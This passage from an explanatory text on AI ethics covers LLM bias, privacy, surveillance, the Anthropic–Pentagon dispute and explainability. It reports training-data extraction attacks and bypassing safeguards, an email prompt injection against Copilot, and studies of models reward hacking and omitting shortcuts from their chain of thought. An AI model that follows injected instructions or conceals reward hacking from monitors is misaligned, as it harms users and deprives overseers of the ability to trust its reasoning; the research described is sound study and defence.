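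Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, found that a GPT-5 chat model strongly favored disadvantaged patients. They had the model make 30,618 choices between two patients with the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. They estimate that it would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise similar white one 81% of the time, and a Black patient over a white one 66% of the time. It would choose a high-status professional such as a banker or surgeon over a service worker only about 30% of the time. The model had to pick one patient, which can turn a slight preference into a large gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models they tested always rated applicants with otherwise identical files as tied.

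When the question is plainly about hiring, recent language models mostly treat minority names as well as white names or better. Favoring minority names can still be unfair, because a white applicant can also lose an interview over a name. Prejudice against minorities is easier to find when the clue to someone's race is less obvious. It would therefore be wrong to say that language models in general discriminate against Black applicants, or that developers have solved the problem.

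### Dialect prejudice

One such clue is dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed twelve models tweets in African American English and standard English, some matched in meaning, and asked about their writers without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the African American English speakers and 62.1% of the standard English speakers. When the defendants were guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the standard English speakers to death.

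These trials are very artificial, but the models' answers to direct questions make the result more worrying. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive. Training on human feedback had made these open stereotypes more positive but left the hidden ones about as strong as before.

Newer models still show the prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated the same self-introductions as less professional when they were written in African American English, and all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable, by about 30 percentage points on average. Yet all 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names.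 Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. He used only 15 pairs of introductions, which he wrote with many dialect features, so the 30 points may not carry over to real applications, but these limits do less to explain why names had the opposite effect.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) also found that ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, linked speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative traits. The prejudice can also grow when a model compares people directly, as it would when ranking candidates. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect of dialect was about 50% larger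 when it saw both tweets together.

One likely cause is a lack of training examples. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major training datasets. Kondapally and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score, which reduced the gap for some traits but widened it for others. The newest models in these dialect studies date from 2025, so it is unclear how much prejudice remains in the latest ones.

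### Treating everyone equally badly

A bank's software could ignore people's finances and deny half of all applicants at random. It would have demographic parity and equal error rates, and if the groups were equally creditworthy, it would have predictive parity as well. It would then satisfy every measure in this section, even though it turned away thousands of people who could have repaid a loan.

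Real systems can have some of this arbitrariness. The GPT-5 model that Gandhi and Balas tested chose whichever patient came first 76.6% of the time. In the mortgage study, Mistral-7B denied the two versions of each application at almost the same rate, but in most comparisons it gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood versions. An audit of its decisions alone would have missed this difference. The reasons that the four models gave for denials also matched those of real lenders poorly, so an applicant of any race who acted on them might spend a year paying off debt when the real obstacle was something else.

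The people whom the random bank rejects can seriously object that it decided something important about them for no good reason. This isn't a complaint of discrimination, because group fairness is comparative and the bank treats them no worse than anyone else. It fits better under "valid and reliable" on NIST's list than under "fair". Distinguishing the two complaints helps because a developer can remove unequal treatment by making things worse. In the earlier example, flagging 120 more harmless people in group B would equalise the error rates without helping anyone in group A.

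### The objection from institutions and history

Andrew Selbst and colleagues objected more broadly in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that computer scientists define fairness as a property of software rather than of the whole system of people and institutions around it. A risk score can satisfy any fairness formula and still produce unfair sentences if judges follow it for Black defendants and overrule it for white ones. Software that is fair in one county may be unfair in another. They also argued that people need to be able to contest what counts as fair, which a fixed formula does not allow, and that sometimes it is better not to build the tool.

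The COMPAS dispute also shows why history matters. Chouldechova's identity takes the base rates of 51% and 39% as given, but those figures come from records of new offences, and the police do not catch everyone equally often. If they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the gap between the two rates reflects policing. A program can then be perfectly calibrated to a distorted record, much as an American health-care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Even where the record is accurate, the formula does not explain why one group has a higher rate or what anyone should do about it.

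The usual reply is that nobody can show discrimination without measurements. One rejected applicant can't tell whether her age was the reason, and the company can point to something else in her file. A pattern across thousands of applicants is harder to dismiss. Disparate-impact claims like the one against Workday depend on such patterns, and New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants and women as well as older workers.

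Selbst's objection is strongest against a company that passes one test and declares its product fair. It is much weaker against using a failed test as evidence, since an institution should have to account for a large unexplained gap whichever definition of fairness is right. Measurement also depends on institutions collecting the right data. Agarwal and colleagues could compare the models' reasons with those of real lenders because American law makes lenders report why they deny mortgages.

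## Privacy and surveillance

To check whether a lender's software treats Black and white applicants equally, an auditor needs to know each applicant's race. Some applicants would rather not disclose it, and someone could use the same records to discriminate. Catalogues of AI risks usually list such concerns under "privacy" and often put surveillance there too. But people can have good reason to object to surveillance even when nobody has mishandled their information.

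*Privacy* concerns whether information about a person goes only where it should. *Surveillance* is systematic watching that gives the watcher power over other people. A hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's file out of curiosity violates the neighbour's privacy, but one look is not surveillance. A police force that films every demonstration from the street and keeps a list of who came is conducting surveillance. The list may be accurate and the filming lawful, and the marchers showed their faces in public, but some who hear about the list will stay at home next time, and the police could use it against anyone who does come.

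### Contextual integrity

Information can be private without being secret, since people routinely confide in doctors, lawyers and friends. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that each setting has its own norms about how information should travel, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. The later form of her theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or for money.

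Changing one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. When Character.AI put its users' chats up for sale, it changed the recipient and the terms without changing the chats themselves.

Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply where norms are new or bad. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot is more like a diary, a friend or a search engine. The norm of keeping family matters within the family has protected violent husbands. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of existing norms but accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better, as when hospitals share records to study a disease. People will disagree about what those purposes are. Even so, her test explains why "the data was already public" is often a poor defence.

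### What a model can reveal

Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, and they sometimes store a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call *memorisation*. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of which matched web pages exactly. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

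Later models also memorise their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book after they bypassed its safeguards, but got only about 4% of it from GPT-4.1. Earlier research found that models memorise a passage more readily the more often it occurs in their training data. A famous book is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet. Someone whose address appears on a single web page is therefore at less risk than someone whose details are in a leaked file that hundreds of sites have copied.

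*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be damaging even if the attacker recovers none of the text. If a hospital trained a model only on the notes of HIV patients, anyone who could show that a man's notes were among them would know his diagnosis. A model tends to give higher probability to text it was trained on, so attackers check whether the probability it gives a text is higher than the probabilities from other models that were not trained on it.

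It is difficult to tell whether a particular passage was in a large language model's training data, because these models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested a strong attack of this kind on models with up to a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked the training passage higher less than 70% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack therefore gives only weak evidence about any one person. A small model trained repeatedly on a few thousand medical records would be much more vulnerable.

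A model can also infer personal traits from text that looks harmless. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as their location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but Melbourne is known for hook turns. Deleting names and addresses would not have protected this commuter, nor would stopping the model from memorising anything about him.

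### Differential privacy

The best-known mathematical protection against memorisation and membership inference is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as one that computes a statistic or trains a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

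Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

When ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, so every result is almost equally likely with or without a given person's data. An attacker who sees the result can then learn very little about whether that person took part or what they said. A larger ε allows a bigger difference and gives less protection.

A survey method called *randomised response*, which is older than the definition, shows how this works. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its employees have stolen from it. Each employee secretly tosses a coin. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An employee who has stolen says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, and the ratio is reversed for "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3,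 or about 1.1.

A manager learns only a little from a "yes". If 10% of employees have stolen, the answer raises the probability that this one has from 10% to 25%. The company can still estimate the share of thieves among all employees. If the true share is q, the expected share of people saying "yes" is 3/4 × q + 1/4 × (1 − q), or 1/4 + q/2. If 3,000 out of 10,000 employees say "yes", the estimate of q is 2 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 10%. This estimate is less precise, with a margin of error about three times as large as it would be with honest answers. Repeating the survey weakens the protection. If everyone answers the same question twice with new tosses, the ratio can reach 9 and ε doubles.

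Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts and applying them to a particular person. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more whether or not he took part in the study. Similarly, a differentially private model could still place the commuter in Melbourne, because the link between hook turns and the city can be learned without his data.

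The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. Google trained VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, with differential privacy throughout, at an ε of at most 2 and with a tiny allowance for exceeding the bound. But the guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so someone whose divorce comes up in a hundred other people's messages has much weaker protection. The method also made the model less capable, and Google compared its abilities with those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

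Finally, the definition of differential privacy covers only the procedure's output. In randomised response, the company never receives the true answers. More often, an organisation collects the true data and adds the noise later, so it can still read, sell or lose the originals. A government could record where every citizen goes, publish differentially private traffic statistics and keep the full record for its police.

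### Agents with access to email and accounts

Many of these protections are less relevant to personal AI agents, because the private information is not in the training data. An agent that books travel and answers email needs to read the user's inbox, calendar and perhaps bank statements. The user has agreed to this access, but the risk is that the agent then passes on some of what it has read.

Agents can leak private information even without an attacker. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) tests whether agents respect contextual privacy norms. For example, a model might see a user's messages about a friend's illness and then have to write to someone who shouldn't know about it. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. Yet models often answered correctly when asked directly whether sharing the information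 would be acceptable. The leak rates are a poor guide to current agents, which use much newer models, but the difference between the models' answers and their actions shows that a developer can't check an agent's discretion just by asking it about privacy.

Attackers can also exploit the agent's access. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out as if the user had written them. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out information from a user's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information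 out. Removing any one of these would prevent the theft, but an email assistant needs all three to be useful. Developers can make agents ask for approval before they send anything, but people who approve many messages a day may stop reading them.

Even if an agent never leaks personal information, its provider still holds a detailed record of someone's life, which a hacker might steal or a court might demand. Providers also monitor conversations to catch misuse, so using the service involves some surveillance.

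### Face recognition and the objection to being watched

Suppose cameras in a railway station scan a million faces, including those of ten people the police want, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,000 people by mistake. Even if it also catches all ten wanted people, about 99% of its alerts will be wrong despite the low error rate, because so few people in the crowd are wanted.

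Real systems can do far better than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. It credited the cameras with 962 arrests. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people, which raises a concern about bias, though ten cases are too few to measure it precisely.

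Unequal accuracy has been the best-known complaint about facial analysis software since *Gender Shades* (2018). Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had three commercial programs guess the sex of 1,270 members of parliament from their photographs. The highest error rate among the programs was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies then improved their products, and within about a year Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5%.

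Software for recognising who someone is, a different task from guessing their sex, has also improved. In NIST's tests, the best programs now miss well under 1% of matches between good photographs. Some software in use is less accurate. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police forces used to search their national database of custody photographs. At a low matching threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The government said it had bought a replacement that could run without significant bias.

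If the replacement facial recognition software works, police will question fewer innocent Black people, which is a gain. But it doesn't help someone who objects to having her movements recorded on the way to a mosque, a union meeting or an abortion clinic. It makes her easier to follow, and if the old software was worse at recognising people who look like her, she loses some protection that its errors gave her.

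Supporters of live face recognition reply that the police delete faces that match nobody on their watchlist, and that officers have always looked out for wanted people. This is a reasonable defence of a short list of people wanted for violent crimes, but a weaker defence of the cameras, because officials could add protesters or journalists to the list without changing any equipment. Rules about who can go on the list, and independent checks on whether the police follow them, therefore matter at least as much as the error rate.

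### Reading and linking records

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could read. Even East Germany's secret police, with about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million, couldn't read everything they collected.

Language models remove much of this limit. Suppose each of 300 million people writes and receives 5,000 words a day. A human would need about 20 minutes to read one person's daily text, so reading everyone's would take 12.5 million people working eight hours a day. The same text is about two trillion tokens. In 2025 several developers charged ten cents per million tokens for their smallest models, so reading it all would cost about $200,000 a day, which many governments could easily afford. Small models make mistakes, but an agency could use them to pick out a few messages for a better model or a human to check.

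Models also make it easier to connect records that people had kept apart. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used them to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts from their writing alone. In their most successful test, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of their guesses were correct. The best older method found almost none. A person who writes about her health under one name and her job under another used to be fairly safe, because nobody would spend hours comparing the two.

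AI makes it easier to read people's messages in bulk, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem. A model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 300 million people as terrorists would produce 300,000 false suspects. This would be a serious obstacle for an agency looking for a few hundred terrorists. It would matter less to a government that wanted to intimidate its critics, because there are more of them to find and even a mistaken visit from the police frightens people. This is partly why some people who work within the existential-risk framing worry that AI surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent.

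### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fell out over whether existing law is enough to prevent this kind of surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two limits. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, or he might use the Defense Production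 Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic's chief executive refused, arguing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Amodei accepted that weapons which choose and attack targets without a human might become vital to national defence, but objected that current AI was too unreliable to control them. Better models could resolve that objection, but they would also make the surveillance he described more effective.

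Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). He added that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

Parnell's assurance does not fully answer Amodei, because the two seem to mean different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell was talking about something the law already forbids. Amodei included cases where the government lawfully buys records and analyzes them, which a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow.

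The Pentagon has a better argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company, and a commander cannot plan around a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He writes that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when the military depends on its product and it keeps control over lawful military uses. As an example, Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. That would be a bad arrangement in an emergency. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions and that its two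 limits concerned broad areas of use.

But the military can avoid this uncertainty by buying from another company. It already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Amodei offered to help it switch. Anthropic's refusal could therefore do little to prevent surveillance if another company was willing to provide the technology.

The government went much further than changing suppliers. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two separate courts.

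The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

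The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer relied less on sabotage than on trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Anthropic's lawyer answered that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it without applying a label that damaged the company's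 reputation (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to resolve it. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intentions, because it depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also held that Anthropic's inability to alter a model already in use didn't matter, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would shape their behaviour through training. On free speech, the majority disagreed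 with Lin's finding of retaliation and concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighboring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her as saying that Congress did not mean to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

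The majority's reading of a broadly worded law is plausible, but Henderson's warning matters for surveillance. If a supplier can lose its government business for openly refusing to allow a lawful use, fewer suppliers will refuse, and the limits will have to come from Congress and the courts. Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI to build profiles of Americans from records it has bought.

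On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still open and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

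## Transparency and explanation

People can contest a profile or a decision only if they know it exists. Most catalogues of AI principles therefore call for "transparency", but the word covers four different things.

*Disclosure* means telling people that AI is in use. A patient who knows that a chatbot answered her question can decide to ask a nurse as well.

*Documentation* means recording what went into a model and how it performed in tests. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records who collected the data, from whom and why. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, which list a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups. Their readers are mostly professionals, such as a hospital buyer checking whether the developers of skin-cancer software tested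 it on dark skin.

*Explanation* means giving people the reasons for decisions that affect them. A rejected borrower wants to know what counted against her and whether she can do anything about it.

*Interpretability* means understanding how a model works internally. Engineers and safety researchers need this understanding to predict how the model will behave in untested situations.

### What developers publish

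The Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly measures documentation of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that companies build other products on. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argues that academics, policymakers and consumers seeking redress need to know more about these models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 items, with one point for each item a company disclosed in enough detail. Of these items, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including tests for risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with help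 from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The 13 companies' final scores averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned 15% of the available points. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Companies can use good test scores to sell a product, but disclosing a risk might help someone sue them. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't tell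 whether a model was trained on the test questions. Many developers publish model cards, but six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

The average score was 58 in 2024, but the drop since then probably exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous items unchanged and made several others stricter. Still, some companies clearly are disclosing less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

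A high score does not mean that a model is safe, because a company earns the same point for publishing alarming test results as for reassuring ones. It can also earn a point for energy use by saying that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does. A perfect score is not always desirable either, because publishing some details could help attackers.

### Counterfactual explanations

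A *counterfactual explanation* is meant to explain an individual decision, which a model card cannot do. If a bank refuses a borrower a loan, the explanation describes what would have had to be different for her to get it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000.

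Suppose the bank's software scores each applicant by taking her income in thousands of pounds and subtracting twice her debt in thousands. It subtracts another 10 if she earns less than £35,000 and owes more than £8,000. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 30 − 20 − 10 = 0.

To find a counterfactual, the bank changes one fact, keeps the others the same and reruns the software until the decision changes. With an income of £45,000, the applicant would score 45 − 20 = 25. If she instead paid off £7,500 of her debt, she would score 30 − 5 = 25. If she both earned £5,000 more and paid off £5,000 of debt, she would score 35 − 10 = 25.

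Nobody has to understand the software to do this, so the method also works on a model with billions of parameters, and the bank can keep its formula secret. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The most useful counterfactual depends on the person's aim. Suppose the software also favoured applicants under 40. Telling a woman of 45 that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger is useless as advice, but it could be strong evidence of discrimination. A bank that can choose which counterfactual to give her will probably mention her debt, which would be true but would not reveal that her age also counted against her.

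Counterfactuals also hold everything else constant, when in practice other factors may change too. A loan applicant who earns more has often changed jobs, and a lender may count that against her. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest calculating some changes together, such as income and career. Finally, a correct explanation does not make a decision sensible. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn, which explains the trust but doesn't justify it.

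### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* divides the responsibility for a score among the facts that went into it. One popular method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For the same loan, it works like this:

1. Choose a baseline for comparison, such as a typical applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £5,000. This person scores 40 − 10 = 30.
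2. Replace the baseline's facts with the real applicant's, one at a time. Changing the income to £30,000 lowers the score from 30 to 20. Changing the debt to £10,000 then lowers it from 20 to 0. In this order, income costs 10 points and debt costs 20.
3. Do it again in the other order. Changing the debt lowers the score from 30 to 20, and changing the income then lowers it to 0. Now debt costs 10 points and income costs 20.
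4. Average the results. Income and debt each cost the applicant 15 points, which together make up the whole difference of 30.

The order matters because the extra 10-point penalty applies only when income is low and debt is high, so all 10 points are attributed to whichever fact changes last. Averaging over the possible orders splits those points equally between the two facts. With 20 facts there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so programs usually estimate the average.

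The answer also depends on the baseline. If the bank compared the applicant with someone who earns £30,000 and owes nothing, who also scores 30, debt would account for the whole difference in score. Both calculations are correct answers to different questions, and a customer who sees only the final numbers can't tell which question the bank asked. She also can't tell from the numbers what to do. "Fifteen points each" suggests that she has two problems to fix, when paying off enough debt would be sufficient.

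### Explanations that are plausible but false

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew attention in 2020 to the difference between faithful and plausible explanations, which people often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what caused the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing.

Suppose a hiring tool marks a woman down because she graduated in 1985, but the employer's software tells her the reason is that she lacks leadership experience. She has never managed anyone, so she believes this false explanation and signs up for a management course. She could find out that it is false only by testing the tool, which would give her the same score if she added leadership experience and a higher one if she gave a later graduation date.

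Someone could also produce false explanations on purpose. Attribution methods test a model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that could tell the two apart. It judged real defendants from the COMPAS data purely by race, but judged artificial ones by an irrelevant fact the researchers had added. LIME, another attribution method, then reported that the irrelevant fact mattered most. A dishonest lender could use the same trick to pass an audit.

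### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision could seriously harm someone, institutions should not rely on after-the-fact explanations of a *black box*, a model that is secret or too complicated for people to understand. Such an explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, the institution could use the simpler model instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it doesn't know whether her case is one of them.

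Rudin's solution is to start with a model that people can follow. For example, a short set of rules predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone of any age with more than three. A defendant can see that these rules use age and sex, and can object. He can also spot a mistake in his record, which is much harder with COMPAS's secret formula. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, Rudin complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build such a model.

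One reply to Rudin is that her argument works best for data that fits in a table with a few meaningful columns. She gives an example from computer vision, but nobody has found a short set of rules that can answer legal questions as well as a large language model. Another reply, from the philosopher Alex John London in 2019, is that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If careful trials show that a diagnostic program saves lives, it would be strange to reject it because nobody can explain it. Simple models don't always help people catch errors, either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people estimating apartment prices were worse at noticing a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

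These replies do little to defend COMPAS. A patient mainly wants a treatment that works, but a defendant is entitled to challenge the reasons for his sentence, and good average results don't reveal those reasons. Where a simple model predicts equally well, a court has no good reason to use a secret one. Language models have no simple alternative of similar ability, so people who want to understand them need other methods.

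### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is useful evidence because a model often needs it to do the work, much as a person needs paper for long division. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check the reasoning a stronger model wrote during programming tasks for signs of reward hacking, or scoring well through shortcuts. Reading the reasoning could reveal far more reward hacking than checking only the model's actions and outputs.

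A model's reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned this only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make omissions easier. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet.

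Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. But according to further figures that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less.

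The penalty made reasoning that mentioned a shortcut less rewarding, so training favoured reasoning that didn't. This could have happened without the model intending to deceive anyone. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Even at the end, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading. But anyone counting only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

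### Research on model internals

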